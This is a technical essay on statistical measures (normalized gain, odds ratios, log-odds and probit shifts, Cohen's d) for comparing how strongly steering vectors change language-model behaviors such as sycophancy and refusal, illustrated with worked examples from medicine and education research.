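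Physics teachers have long used this formula, which they call the normalized gain, to compare classes whose students start with different knowledge. *A comparison of Hake's g and Cohen's d for analyzing gains* (2016) recounts how Marx and Cummings objected to its asymmetric range and proposed a "normalized change" instead. The normalized change divides a loss by the starting score, so the fall from 0.95 to 0.90 becomes about −0.05.

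Physics teachers also disagree about whether the formula removes the influence of the baseline, as intended. Marx and Cummings thought that it favored classes with low starting scores. *Effectiveness of flip teaching on engineering students' performance in the physics lab* (2020) cites a later analysis by Nissen and colleagues, which found that it favored classes with high starting scores. *Content Sequencing and its Impact on Student Learning in Electromagnetism* (2019) describes a reply to such findings, which is that students with high starting scores may also reason better, and leaving reasoning ability out of the analysis would make the formula look biased when it isn't. The same problem could arise with steering. If behaviors with high baselines show larger normalized gains, the formula may favor high baselines, or those behaviors may be easier to steer.

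Siu and colleagues chose not to normalize side effects. Their measure, entanglement, is the root mean square of the raw changes on all datasets outside the target perspective. They point out that normalization would treat a rise from 99% to 100% as equal to a rise from 0% to 100%, because both use all the available headroom. The first would hardly matter in practice. They also had many combinations of model and dataset, each with its own baseline. In raw terms, suppressing refusal changed social behaviors such as sycophancy by 12.9 points and reasoning by 0.9 points.

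That is a sensible choice for side effects, but it causes a problem when the study divides effectiveness by entanglement to rate each trade-off, because effectiveness is a share of headroom and entanglement is in points. On Gemma, the best ratio is 7.05 for bias and 5.96 for refusal, so bias steering appears to offer the better trade-off. But if Gemma's bias baselines were about 0.75, normalization multiplied its bias gains by four and left its refusal gains almost unchanged. With both measures in points, the ratios would be roughly 1.8 for bias and 5.8 for refusal. Raj avoided this problem by measuring behavioral gains as plain differences in average probability and setting the limits on lost accuracy in percentage points.

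### Choosing the ratio by the direction of the effect

In 1958 the physician and biostatistician Mindel Sheps proposed choosing between the two ratios by using the number of people the treatment could affect as the denominator. A treatment that reduces an outcome can help only people who would otherwise have had it, while one that causes an outcome can affect only people who would otherwise have escaped it.

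*The choice of effect measure for binary outcomes* (Huitfeldt, Goldstein and Swanson, 2018) illustrates the rule with a drug that raises the risk of a side effect from 2% to 3% in a trial. Suppose doctors want to predict the risk in a population with a baseline of 10%. Multiplying the baseline by 1.5, the trial's risk ratio, gives 15%. Another method uses the people who would have escaped the side effect without the drug. In the trial, 97 out of 98 of them (about 99%) still escaped it with the drug. Applying that share to the 90% who would escape it in the new population gives a risk of 10.9%. Using the risk ratio means assuming, without a stated reason, that people who would otherwise have been fine are far more vulnerable to the drug in the new population.

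The argument becomes precise with two probabilities. For a model, let G be the probability that a prompt which showed the behavior without steering still shows it with steering. Let H be the probability that a prompt which didn't show it still doesn't. Then

q = p × G + (1 − p) × (1 − H)

If steering only removes the behavior, H is 1 and G equals q/p. If steering only adds the behavior, G is 1 and H equals the ratio of non-occurrence, (1 − q)/(1 − p). So if G and H are the same on two sets of prompts with different baselines, the ratio Sheps recommended will also be the same on both.

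Baker and Jackson's generalised relative risk reduction covers both falls and rises in a single measure. For a rate that moves from p to q, it is (q − p)/p if the rate falls and (q − p)/(1 − p) if it rises, so it ranges from −1 to 1. Physics teachers use the same rule to calculate normalized change. The measure is −0.40 for sycophancy and −0.75 for refusal. Counting compliance instead of refusal changes only the sign of the refusal figure, to +0.75.

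Exchanging the steered and unsteered models does change the size of the value. A vector that lowers refusal from 8% to 2% has a value of −0.75, but one that raises it from 2% to 8% has a value of +0.06. A reader who saw only these values would think the decrease was twelve times as large as the increase, although both are 6 percentage points. For rare outcomes that a treatment increases, Huitfeldt, Goldstein and Swanson suggest that researchers may use the difference in rates instead. A safety team should also prefer that difference when a vector makes a rare harmful behavior more common.

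#### A mechanism that would justify it

*Shall we count the living or the dead?* (Huitfeldt, Fox and colleagues, 2021) describes mechanisms that would keep the recommended ratio constant. In these mechanisms, some unmeasured feature of each person determines whether the treatment works. The feature must be equally common in both populations and independent of the baseline risk, and the treatment must never act in the opposite direction. The paper calls the last two conditions strong assumptions. The 2018 paper gives the example of a bacterial gene that makes an infection treatable with an antibiotic. If the gene is equally common in two towns and doesn't affect untreated patients, the drug prevents the same share of deaths in both, even if one town's patients are older and sicker.

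Russian roulette, which Colnet and colleagues analyze in detail, is an example of a harmful switch. One round kills one player in six, so the survival rate is always 5/6 of what it would have been without the game. If everyone would otherwise have survived the study, the game raises the death rate by 16.7 percentage points. If 60% would have died of something else, it raises the death rate by only 6.7 points.

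A steering vector would fit the first pattern if it prevented three in four needless refusals, whatever their cause, and never created new ones. The relative reduction would then be 75% on both easy and difficult prompt sets. A vector would fit the roulette pattern if it triggered flattery on a fixed share of the prompts where the model would otherwise have been candid. That would justify headroom normalization, which is otherwise supported only by the general idea that progress is harder near the top.

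Added vectors may not work this way. In a two-choice test, answers are easiest to change when the model was nearly undecided, because their logit margins are close to zero. The margins also determine the baseline, so a prompt's susceptibility isn't independent of the baseline. If a vector moved every margin by the same amount, the log-odds shift would be more likely to stay constant.

Steering may also push some prompts the wrong way. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) measures reliability by the share of prompts on which the vector lowers the margin when it should raise it. A lower margin doesn't always change the answer, so this share can overstate the problem for rates. But when answers do change in both directions, the ordinary ratio can mislead badly. In an example from the 2018 paper, a treatment given to two populations prevents 95% of the cases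 that would have occurred in each and causes the outcome in 1% of everyone else. It cuts the risk from 5% to 1.2% in one population but doubles it from 0.5% to about 1% in the other.

In medicine, researchers can't measure G and H without further assumptions, because nobody can observe the same patient both treated and untreated. Steering researchers can run the same prompts with and without steering and count the changes in each direction. Suppose that, of the 16 prompts the unsteered model refused, 13 became compliant, and that one of the other 184 became a refusal. The total is still 4 refusals, and the relative reduction is still 75%. Applying that reduction to a prompt set with a baseline of 1% gives a predicted refusal rate of 0.25%, but using the separate counts gives 0.7%, almost three times as high.

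When a model samples its replies at random, some will change between runs even without steering. Researchers can estimate how many by running the unsteered model twice. If a table shows how many prompts lost each behavior and how many gained it, readers can check whether a ratio is likely to carry over to another baseline.

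## Odds ratios and log-odds shifts

If a behavior occurs at rate p, its odds are p/(1 − p). A rate of 50% gives odds of 1, and a rate of 20% gives odds of 0.25. The odds ratio is the odds with steering divided by the odds without it. The log-odds shift is the natural logarithm of the odds ratio, which equals the change in ln(p/(1 − p)).

For the invented case, the calculation runs as follows (the last row uses a related scale, explained below):

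| | Sycophancy (50% to 30%) | Refusal (8% to 2%) |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline odds | 0.50/0.50 = 1 | 0.08/0.92 = 0.087 |
| Steered odds | 0.30/0.70 = 0.43 | 0.02/0.98 = 0.020 |
| Odds ratio | 0.43 | 0.23 |
| Log-odds shift | −0.85 | −1.45 |
| Probit shift | −0.52 | −0.65 |

Taking the logarithm of the odds ratio gives opposite changes the same size with opposite signs. A vector that raised refusal from 2% to 8% would have a shift of +1.45, and one that lowered it from 8% to 2% would have a shift of −1.45. Counting compliant replies instead of refusals also changes only the sign, because swapping the two outcomes inverts the odds ratio, as Colnet and colleagues note. The relative reduction lacks both properties, so its size can change when the direction is reversed or the outcomes are swapped.

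The odds ratio also never predicts an impossible rate. Applying sycophancy's odds ratio to a baseline of 8% gives 3.6%. For the harder prompts that the unsteered model refuses 30% of the time, the ratio of refusals predicted a refusal rate of 7.5% and the ratio of compliant replies predicted 25.4%. The odds ratio predicts 9.1% whichever outcome the team counts, though that forecast could still be wrong.

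People misread odds ratios, however. Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Is OR “portable” in meta-analysis?*, give the example of a risk rising from 40% to 80%. The odds ratio is 6, so readers tend to think the risk grew sixfold when it only doubled. A rise from 96% to 99.5% has an even larger odds ratio, 8.29. When a behavior is rare, the odds ratio is close to the ratio of the rates (for refusal, 0.23 and 0.25 respectively). The two ratios can also give different estimates of how much stronger one effect is than another. In the simplest case in *Distributional interaction*, this difference becomes appreciable as the baseline approaches 10%.

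### One shift at three baselines

A log-odds shift of −1 multiplies the odds by 0.37 everywhere, but its effect on the rate depends on where the behavior starts:

| Baseline | Steered rate | Percentage-point change | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.7% | −1.3 | 63% |
| 50% | 26.9% | −23.1 | 46% |
| 98% | 94.7% | −3.3 | 3% |

For a small shift s, the rate changes by about s × p(1 − p). The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 at a baseline of 50% and about 0.02 at 2% or 98%. The two outer rows differ because the behavior that starts at 98% moves toward the steep middle of the curve, while the one that starts at 2% moves away from it.

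A constant log-odds shift is approximately a constant relative reduction in the behavior at low baselines, while at high baselines it multiplies the share of replies without the behavior by an approximately constant factor (here 2.6, from 2% to 5.3%). Assuming a constant log-odds shift is therefore close to applying Sheps's rule when reducing a rare behavior, but quite different when reducing a common one.

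### The probit alternative

The probit scale also stretches differences between rates near 0% and 100%. It converts a rate to the point on a standard bell curve that has that share of the area to its left, so 50% becomes 0, 30% becomes −0.52, 8% becomes −1.41 and 2% becomes −2.05.

Suppose the logit margins across a test's prompts follow a normal distribution, and the model shows the behavior whenever the margin is above zero. Moving every margin by the same amount then produces the same probit shift at any baseline, equal to that amount divided by the margins' standard deviation. If the margins instead follow a logistic distribution, which has a similar shape but heavier tails, the log-odds shift stays constant instead.

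Two rates aren't enough to determine which curve is right, and the choice of curve affects the comparison. Refusal moved 71% further than sycophancy in log-odds but only 24% further in probits. If sycophancy had fallen to 24% instead of 30%, refusal would still have moved further in log-odds (−1.45 against −1.15) but less in probits (−0.65 against −0.71). A ranking that reverses between two such similar curves is too fragile to report as a finding about the model.

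### Why adding a vector might produce a constant shift

Medical researchers have had little theory to help them choose an effect measure. Wang, Boissel and Nony (2009) wrote in *Revisiting the relationship between baseline risk and risk under treatment* that the constant relative risk and the constant odds ratio both rested on purely empirical considerations. Steering researchers have a better basis for choosing, because they know exactly what the intervention does to the model's activations. Bigelow and colleagues use this to derive a constant log-odds shift.

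They begin with the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a model represents each concept as a direction in the space of its activations. The activations x for a prompt are then a sum of many such directions, each present in some amount and nearly perpendicular to the others. Bigelow and colleagues also assume that a simple weighted sum of the activations gives the log-odds of the concept, as in a logistic classifier:

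ln(p/(1 − p)) = w · x + b

The weights w point along the concept's direction, and w · x means multiplying the matching entries of the two lists and adding up the results. Steering replaces x with x + αv, so the log-odds become

w · (x + αv) + b = (w · x + b) + α(w · v)

The bracket on the right is the unsteered log-odds, and the other term is the shift. The shift doesn't contain x, so it is the same for every prompt, whatever its starting point. It is proportional to the coefficient, and w · v is the shift per unit of the coefficient. Since w · v can differ between behaviors, it is a natural candidate for what "more steerable" means, provided that the vectors have comparable lengths.

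Bigelow and colleagues interpret the shift in Bayesian terms, as a change in the model's prior belief in a concept. Examples in the prompt act as evidence, which adds to the log-odds separately. With N examples, their full formula is

log-odds = aα + b + γNᵏ

The exponent k is below 1, so each further example adds less than the one before.

#### The persona test

Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula on five sets of 1,000 yes/no questions about psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism, moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning. Each question asks whether the model would say a given statement. "Yes" matches the persona for half the statements and "no" for the other half, so a vector that only made the model say "yes" more often would not make its answers match the persona more often overall.

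Before the question, they placed between 0 and 128 exchanges in which the assistant had answered in character. They tested every combination of 25 exchange counts and 29 steering coefficients, averaging the probability of a persona-matching answer over 100 random sequences for each. They fitted a, b, γ and k to these 725 averages, leaving out two or three neighboring steering coefficients at a time and predicting their results. In Llama 3.1 8B, the correlation between held-out predictions and actual behavior averaged 0.98 over the five sets. The average was 0.97 or 0.98 in three other models, including one with 70 billion parameters.

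One strength of the design is that the examples move the baseline from low to nearly 100% without changing the behavior or the vector. This tests whether a single value of a works at very different starting points, which is necessary for comparing behaviors with unequal baselines.

But the correlation is less impressive than it looks, because it pools the effect of the examples with the effect of steering. The examples alone can take a persona from rare to near certain, so a formula that predicted their effect accurately and the effect of steering only roughly could still correlate well with the results. Correlation also doesn't measure consistent errors, so predictions that were always ten points too high would correlate perfectly with the results.

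Bigelow and colleagues derived their formula for single prompts but tested it on averages over 100 sequences, and they acknowledge that it fits averages better than raw data. For traits the model already tends to show, such as an interest in science, the correlation fell to 0.87. The formula may also fit less well for sycophancy, which often starts at 50% or more. The persona tests covered only two-answer questions and one way of making vectors. In Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, steering had no clear effect.

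The shift is also constant only over a limited range. Bigelow and colleagues found the expected pattern for coefficients between −3 and 3 for the first three personas, but only between −1.5 and 1.5 for the two nihilistic ones. With much larger coefficients, the answers drifted toward 50%, or chance. If a behavior is common at baseline, this drift could look like a successful intervention. For example, a sycophancy rate that fell from 84% to 50% would have a log-odds shift of −1.66 even if the model were only guessing.

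### Where the straight line ends

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, measured log-odds at higher doses. For each prompt, they took two matched answers, one expressing a concept and one expressing its opposite, and computed the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. They assumed that a general loss of coherence makes both answers less likely by the same factor, which cancels out of the ratio. They tested psychopathy, power-seeking and ten concepts from a steering benchmark called AxBench, in Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B.

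The log-odds typically changed almost linearly at small doses, then bent, and finally leveled off. Changes to the model's weights produced curves of much the same shape as added vectors. Xu and colleagues suggest that a large dose pushes the activations out of the region that the model learned to handle in training, so the later layers can no longer read them properly. They write this as

log-odds = (αs + β) × D + c

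Here, s is the shift per unit of the coefficient, β is the prompt's own starting preference, and c is a constant. D lies between 0 and 1. It is close to 1 at small doses, where the formula reduces to a constant shift, and falls as the dose grows. R² (the share of variation explained) is above 0.95 in most settings, but the curve has nine adjustable numbers, most of them describing D, so R² doesn't measure how straight the line is at small doses.

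The formula has a consequence for comparisons between behaviors. D multiplies the starting preference as well as the push from the vector, so at high doses the shift depends on the baseline. Suppose αs is −2, c is 0, and D has fallen from 1 to 0.5:

| Starting log-odds | Shift when D = 1 | Shift when D = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (a rate of 88%) | −2 | −2 |
| 0 (50%) | −2 | −1 |
| −2 (12%) | −2 | 0 |

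Beyond the linear range, a common behavior would seem easier to suppress than a rare one even if the vector pushed equally hard on both. Log-odds shifts are safest to compare at doses where doubling the coefficient still roughly doubles the shift for each behavior.

### The dispute over portability in medicine

An effect measure is portable if the value found at one baseline also holds at others. In *Questionable utility of the relative risk in clinical research*, Doi, Furuya-Kanamori and colleagues (2020) argued that the odds ratio is portable but the relative risk is not, and that medical trials should therefore stop using the relative risk.

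Their main argument is mathematical. In a made-up example, 77% of people with lung cancer smoke at least ten cigarettes a day, compared with 58% of people without it. Keep those two shares fixed and let the proportion of people with cancer rise from 10% to 90%. The relative risk for smokers then falls from 2.24 to 1.11, while the odds ratio stays at 2.42. Doi and colleagues concluded that the relative risk partly measures how common the disease is. They recommend converting the odds ratio to a treated risk q at whatever baseline p a patient has:

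q = p × OR / (1 + p × (OR − 1))

This is the formula behind the 9.1% forecast for refusal.

The argument is weak because it holds the two shares fixed, and the odds ratio is calculated from those shares, so it is fixed too. Xiao, Chu and colleagues (2021) call this reasoning circular in *Odds Ratios are far from "portable"*. Starting from a fixed relative risk would make the relative risk look portable instead. Data are needed to test whether treatments have a constant odds ratio, because the algebra only shows what follows if they do.

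Across 140,620 trials from the Cochrane database of medical reviews, Doi and colleagues found no association between odds ratios and how common the outcome was. But this pool mixed unrelated treatments for unrelated diseases. In their 2020 paper, Xiao and colleagues looked within 40,243 separate meta-analyses, which each combine trials on a single question. In nearly half, the correlation between odds ratio and baseline had an absolute value above 0.5. Most of the correlations were negative, so odds ratios tended to be higher where baselines were lower.

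That evidence is weaker than it looks. The analysis included meta-analyses with as few as three trials, and with three trials a rank correlation exceeds 0.5 in size a third of the time by chance alone. Chance also makes a negative correlation more likely, because a control group that happens to have unusually many events has a higher measured baseline and a lower odds ratio. Tran and Guolo (2025), in *Modeling the Role of Baseline Risk and Additional Study‐Level Covariates in Meta‐Analysis*, warn that the rate in the control group is only a proxy for the true baseline, and that ignoring its error makes conclusions unreliable.

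The 2020 paper's example of the migraine drug sumatriptan is more convincing. Across 20 trials, a model that allows for sampling error in both groups estimated an odds ratio for headache relief of 6.73 where 10% of placebo patients improved, and 2.56 where 43% did. Applying the overall odds ratio of 3.48 to the 10% baseline predicts that 28% of treated patients will improve, while the model that takes the baseline into account predicts 43%. The relative risk and the difference in rates also varied with the baseline in these trials, so switching to either measure would not have solved the problem.

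Doi's side reworked the critics' examples in *The Odds Ratio is "portable" across baseline risk* (2022) and again found the relative risk at fault. Xiao and colleagues (2021), drawing on 20,198 meta-analyses, reached the more defensible conclusion that portability varied between settings. In some meta-analyses, the relative risk was portable while the odds ratio wasn't. For steering, the derivation by Bigelow and colleagues is therefore a reason to try log-odds first, but portability still needs to be checked for each behavior.

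#### Modeling the baseline and the effect together

Xiao and colleagues suggest estimating how the effect varies with the baseline instead of assuming that some measure stays constant. Their model treats the baseline log-odds and the treated log-odds of each trial as a pair drawn from a two-dimensional bell curve. For a trial with baseline log-odds L, the expected treated log-odds are

μ₁ + k(L − μ₀)

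where μ₀ and μ₁ are the averages without and with treatment. The slope k is the correlation between the two, multiplied by the ratio of their standard deviations. If k is 1, the shift is the same at every baseline.

A steering team could fit this model to a dozen sets of refusal prompts of varying difficulty. Suppose the average log-odds are 0 without steering and −1 with it, and k is 0.7. At a baseline of 50%, the expected shift is −1. At 88%, it is −1.6, which lowers the rate to 60%. At 12%, it is only −0.4, which lowers the rate to 8%. The team could then compare refusal with sycophancy at a shared baseline, instead of comparing one behavior's shift at 8% with the other's at 50%. This comparison depends on having good data near the chosen baseline. If every refusal set started below 15%, a prediction for 50% would depend on the assumption that the relationship stays linear up to that point.

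### Polarized prompts

The average rate hides how the baselines of individual prompts are spread, and the spread alone can change the log-odds shift. Take two behaviors that both start at 50%. For the first, the model is undecided on every prompt. For the second, half the prompts produce the behavior 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. A vector then shifts the log-odds of every prompt by exactly −2:

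| Prompts | Baseline | Steered rate | Log-odds shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| First behavior, all prompts | 50% | 11.9% | −2 |
| Second behavior, high half | 90% | 54.9% | −2 |
| Second behavior, low half | 10% | 1.5% | −2 |
| Second behavior, all prompts | 50% | 28.2% | −0.93 |

The second behavior looks less than half as steerable, although each of its prompts moved at least as much in log-odds. The overall figure is an average of rates, and prompts near the floor add little to the change in that average. Matching the two behaviors' average baselines is otherwise good practice, but it doesn't help here because both already start at 50%.

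Statisticians call the odds ratio non-collapsible, meaning that its overall value needn't be a weighted average of its values in subgroups. In a table in the 2020 paper by Xiao and colleagues, a treatment raises a risk from 60% to 80% in one group and from 20% to 40% in another of the same size. The odds ratio is 2.67 in both groups but 2.25 overall, while the difference in rates is 20 percentage points in each group and overall.

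*The Odds Ratio is "portable" across baseline risk* answers that this is expected and is not a bias. That is correct to an extent, since the −0.93 accurately describes the change in the second behavior's overall odds. But it is a mistake to compare it with the first behavior's −2 and conclude that the vector affects the second behavior less strongly.

Campbell and Jansen (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, show how the same error enters meta-analysis. In their example, a treatment lowers the log-odds of lung disease by 0.5 both in smokers, whose baseline risk is 50%, and in non-smokers, whose baseline risk is 12%. A trial that enrolls equal numbers of each shows a reduction of only about 0.425. Letting the effect vary between trials doesn't fix this, because part of the shrinkage is then counted as real variation in the treatment's effect. Modeling the baseline and the effect together doesn't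 fix it either, because the shrinkage depends on the mix of patients within a trial, not on the trial's average.

Campbell and Jansen propose a "bookend" model, which assumes that the trials with the highest and lowest baselines each contain one type of patient and treats every other trial as a mixture of the two. On simulated data with a true shift of −0.5, it estimated −0.492, while the standard model estimated −0.458. The difference is small compared with the uncertainty in either estimate, and they expect the problem to be minor in most medical applications. They suggest looking into it when the trials' baselines span more than one or two units of log-odds.

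Prompts can easily differ by more than that. The two halves in the table above are 4.4 units apart, and a single test can include questions with margins of 0.5 and 5. Kelkar and colleagues' sycophancy results are consistent with such a spread. CAA lowered Gemma's average margin by 0.88, but the log-odds of its sycophancy rate fell by 0.36. For Qwen, CAA lowered the average margin by 1.97 and the log-odds by about 1.1, while the "Judge" persona vector lowered them by 1.70 and about 0.3. Widely spread margins would produce such gaps, but so would a vector that moved some questions much more than others.

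### Estimating the shift prompt by prompt

Steering researchers can measure the same prompt with and without steering, whereas trial statisticians have to guess at the mix of patients. In a two-choice test, researchers subtract the unsteered margin from the steered margin for each question, then average the differences. The average is −2 for both behaviors in the table. Researchers can also use the individual differences to test the derivation directly, because if the shift is constant, they should all be about the same.

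Free text has no margin to read off, so the team has to sample several replies to each prompt, both with and without steering, and fit a multilevel model:

log-odds for prompt i = b₀ + uᵢ + (b₁ + sᵢ) × z

z is 0 without steering and 1 with it, uᵢ is the difference between the prompt's baseline and the average baseline, and sᵢ is the difference between its shift and the average shift. b₁, the average shift per prompt, is the number to compare between behaviors. If the model refused a prompt in 20 of 20 samples, the log-odds estimated from that prompt alone are infinite (zero counts cause similar problems in significance tests). The multilevel model avoids this by treating the prompts as draws from a common bell curve, which pulls extreme estimates toward the others. When prompts form two distinct groups, as in the table, a single bell curve describes them badly, and the multilevel model should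 include a term for prompt type.

A rougher estimate needs only one sampled reply per prompt with steering and one without. The team counts the prompts that lost the behavior and those that gained it:

shift ≈ ln(gained/lost)

If every prompt has the same true shift and the replies are independent draws, the log of the ratio of gains to losses estimates that shift for any mix of baselines. With 200 polarized prompts like those in the table, about 50 would lose the behavior and 7 would gain it, which gives ln(7/50) = −1.97. The overall rates would give −0.93.

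The refusal example from the discussion of Sheps's rule, in which 13 prompts lost the behavior and one gained it, gives an estimate of −2.6 instead of −1.45. This estimate depends heavily on the one prompt that gained the behavior. If 14 prompts had lost it and two had gained it, the totals would be the same but the estimate would be −1.9. The method also fails if the model always picks its most likely reply, because a uniform downward shift would then produce no gains.

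Sampling temperature, which controls how random the replies are, has to be the same for both behaviors. In a two-choice question, the model divides its margin by the temperature, so halving the temperature doubles every log-odds shift even if the vector doesn't change.

Per-prompt shifts are harder to interpret in practical terms. *Logistic Mixed‐Effects Model Analysis With Pseudo‐Observations for Estimating Risk Ratios* describes such models as the standard approach to clustered yes/no data, but warns that their odds ratios are hard to interpret when events are common. In its example, a trial of a health handbook for pregnant women in Mongolia, 81.7% of women with the handbook and 70.6% of those without it made at least six antenatal visits. The raw odds ratio is 1.9, although women with the handbook were only 16% more likely to make that many visits. A steering team can help readers avoid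 misreading the odds ratio by reporting the steered and unsteered rates next to b₁. The rates also show how much the share of replies with the behavior changed, which an average of margins does not show.

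## Standardized effect sizes for judge scores and logit margins

The measures so far all start from a rate. Many steering results are instead averages in different units, such as a judge score of 40 out of 100 or a logit margin of 1.5. To compare changes in these averages, researchers usually convert each change to a standardized effect size by dividing it by a standard deviation (SD), which measures how widely the scores spread around their average.

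In a hypothetical example, a judge rates sycophancy from 0 to 100 and refusal from 0 to 10. Steering lowers average sycophancy from 50 to 40 and average refusal from 8 to 7. The scores have an SD of 25 for sycophancy and 1 for refusal. Dividing each drop by its SD gives standardized effects of 10/25 = 0.40 for sycophancy and 1/1 = 1.0 for refusal, so refusal seems to have moved two and a half times as far.

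### Choosing a standard deviation

"Cohen's d" is a common name for any such ratio, but the formulas behind it differ. Lakens (2013), in *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science*, sorts them by what they put in the denominator. Applied to steering, the main ones are:

| Measure | Denominator | Main use |
|---|---|---|
| Cohen's d | Pooled SD of the steered and unsteered scores | Separate prompts in each condition |
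| Hedges' g | As for d, with the result multiplied by 1 − 3/(4N − 9) for N scores in total | Small samples |
| Glass's delta | SD of the unsteered scores | Steering may change the spread |
| Paired d | SD of the change on each prompt | Planning how many prompts a test needs |

The pooled SD is the square root of the average of the two variances, weighted by sample size. Hedges' correction removes a slight overestimate in d when samples are small. It lowers d by 1.6% with 24 prompts in each condition and by 0.2% with 200, so it rarely affects a ranking.

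The choice of SD matters far more. Pooling assumes that the intervention shifts the scores without spreading them out. *Standardized or simple effect size* (Baguley, 2009) gives the example of caffeine, which might raise the average heart rate and, at large doses, also make heart rates more variable. Dividing by the larger SD would then understate the effect of the large doses. Similarly, if steering raised the SD of the sycophancy scores from 25 to 35, the pooled SD would be 30.4, and the same 10-point fall would give 0.33 instead of 0.40.

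A steering team should therefore use the SD of the unsteered scores on a stated set of prompts, and keep that SD for every vector and dose it tests on the behavior. Gallardo-Gómez, Richardson and Dwan (2024) give similar advice for medical research in *Standardized mean differences in meta-analysis*. They report that methodologists prefer the SD from before treatment to the SD from after it, and they recommend a fixed reference SD for each scale. They also warn against dividing by the standard error, which measures the uncertainty of an average, not the spread of the scores. With 200 prompts, dividing by the standard error would turn an effect size of 0.40 into 5.7.

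The unsteered SD is a poor denominator when the unsteered model almost never shows the behavior. If a trait score averages 1 out of 100 with an SD of 3, steering the average up to 40 gives a Glass's delta of 13. That number mostly reflects how little the unsteered scores varied, so the raw averages of 1 and 40 are more informative.

### How the prompts change the ranking

The refusal effect of 1.0 came from uniform prompts, where the unsteered model's scores were all close to 8. Suppose the team instead mixes requests the model nearly always refuses with others it mostly helps with. The average could still be 8, but the SD might be 3. If steering again lowers the average by one point, the standardized effect is 1/3, or about 0.33.

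| Test | Change in average | SD | Standardized effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 50 to 40 | 25 | 0.40 |
| Refusal, uniform prompts | 8 to 7 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Refusal, mixed prompts | 8 to 7 | 3 | 0.33 |

Refusal ranks first with uniform prompts and second with mixed ones, although steering moved it by the same amount in both tests. The sycophancy prompts could also be more uniform or more mixed, so neither ranking is much evidence about the two behaviors unless the team can explain why it chose those prompts.

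This has misled psychologists. Baguley describes experiments on how much people slow down when they have to respond to something they were just told to ignore. Older adults slowed by 86 milliseconds and younger ones by 53. But the older adults' response times also varied more, so their standardized effect was smaller, 0.58 compared with 0.83. Buchner and Mayr, who ran the experiments, argued that standardizing had helped create an apparent difference between young and old.

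An unreliable judge has a similar effect, because random errors in its ratings increase the SD. Baguley cites a correction that divides the observed d by the square root of the reliability, the share of the variance in scores that isn't measurement error. Suppose the true effect is 0.50 for two behaviors, but the judge's reliability is 0.81 for one and 0.49 for the other. The observed effects would be 0.45 and 0.35. A team can check the judge's reliability by having it score the same replies twice.

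### Paired scores

Steering experiments usually run the same prompts with and without the vector. The team can then calculate the change on each prompt and divide the average change by the SD of the changes. If the steered and unsteered scores have the same SD and a correlation of r, the SD of the changes is

SD × √(2(1 − r))

The average sycophancy score fell by 10 points. If the correlation between paired scores is 0.9, the standard deviation of the differences is 25 × 0.447 = 11.2, so the paired d is 10/11.2 = 0.89. If the correlation is 0.5, the same 10-point drop gives a paired d of 0.40, equal to the ordinary d.

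Lakens shows the same thing with ten pairs of film ratings that differ by one point on average. The effect size is 1.13 if different people rated each film and 1.50 if the same people rated both. Some statisticians think the larger number is an overestimate. Lakens considers it defensible when the question is about changes within individuals, but generally recommends dividing the mean difference by the average of the two SDs, which ignores the correlation between the paired ratings.

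For steering, the paired d has the advantage that subtracting the two scores removes stable differences between prompts, so mixing easy and hard prompts need not change the result. But it measures how consistently the vector changes scores more than how much it changes them. A vector that lowered every score by exactly one point would have an infinite paired d, because the changes would have no spread.

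The two kinds of d can end up in one dataset. *HumanStudy-Bench* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI agents reproduce the results of 12 psychology studies. It recovers effect sizes from published statistics, using the paired formula for paired tests and the ordinary formula for independent ones. Mixing the formulas does little harm when comparing an agent with human participants on the same test, provided scores correlate about equally strongly in both groups. Using the resulting numbers to rank one psychological effect above another would be a mistake.

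Labels such as "small" also depend on the effect size formula. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki et al., 2026) told models to repeat a fixed sentence while trying to raise a score computed from their own activations. The paper tested the score differences with a paired test but measured their size with the pooled SD, and called effects below 0.5 small. The largest d in a follow-up was 0.25, but the paired d would have been 0.56, above the cutoff, if the paired scores had a correlation of 0.9. The paper applied the same cutoff to Cohen's h for the rates. By the conversion below, an h of 0.5 corresponds to a d of about 0.6 from a baseline of 50% and about 1.2 from a baseline of 2%.

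### Converting an odds ratio to d

A team may have a rate for one behavior and a judge score for another. In 2000, Chinn published a formula for putting them on the same scale:

d = ln(OR) × √3/π ≈ ln(OR)/1.81

Dividing a log-odds shift by 1.81 expresses it in standard deviations, because the standard logistic distribution has an SD of π/√3, or about 1.81. This conversion assumes that the model shows the behavior whenever a hidden score passes a threshold, that these scores follow a logistic distribution, and that steering shifts the distribution without changing its width.

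In the original invented case, where sycophancy fell from 50% to 30% and needless refusal from 8% to 2%, the effects are 0.47 and 0.80. Dividing both log-odds shifts by the same number can't change their order, so the conversion adds nothing when both results are rates. It also assumes that the hidden scores follow a logistic curve. If they follow a normal curve instead, the effects are the probit shifts, 0.52 and 0.65.

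The error from assuming the wrong curve depends on the baseline. Suppose judge scores for sycophancy follow a normal curve with an SD of 25, and steering lowers their average from 50 to 40. The true d is 0.40. Now suppose a team records only whether each score passes a threshold:

| Threshold | Rate before and after | Converted d |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50% to 34% | 0.35 |
| 90 | 5.5% to 2.3% | 0.50 |

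The conversion makes the same change look over 40% larger when the team counts only extreme replies. This inflation alone could make a rare behavior measured as a rate outrank a common one measured as a score.

Chinn also warns that standardized effects are valid only if studies have comparable variation. The SD of a judge score includes the judge's own errors, while the hidden SD behind a rate depends on how the prompts and replies vary. If the team has judge scores for one behavior and rates for the other, it can check the conversion on the scored behavior by using a threshold to turn the scores into rates, then comparing the d converted from those rates with the d calculated directly from the scores.

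### Lumpy judge scores

Cohen's d, Hedges' g and Glass's delta all assume normally distributed scores with equal variances, as *The accuracy of effect-size estimates under normals and contaminated normals in meta-analysis* notes. Judge scores can break both assumptions. A judge might give almost every reply a 0 or a 10, or use only three of the eleven available scores.

Two invented sets of refusal scores show what an average can hide:

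| | Mostly all or nothing | Every reply softens |
|---|---|---|
| Unsteered scores | 80% score 10, 20% score 0 | 25% score 9, 50% score 8, 25% score 7 |
| Steered scores | 70% score 10, 30% score 0 | 25% score 8, 50% score 7, 25% score 6 |
| Average | 8 to 7 | 8 to 7 |
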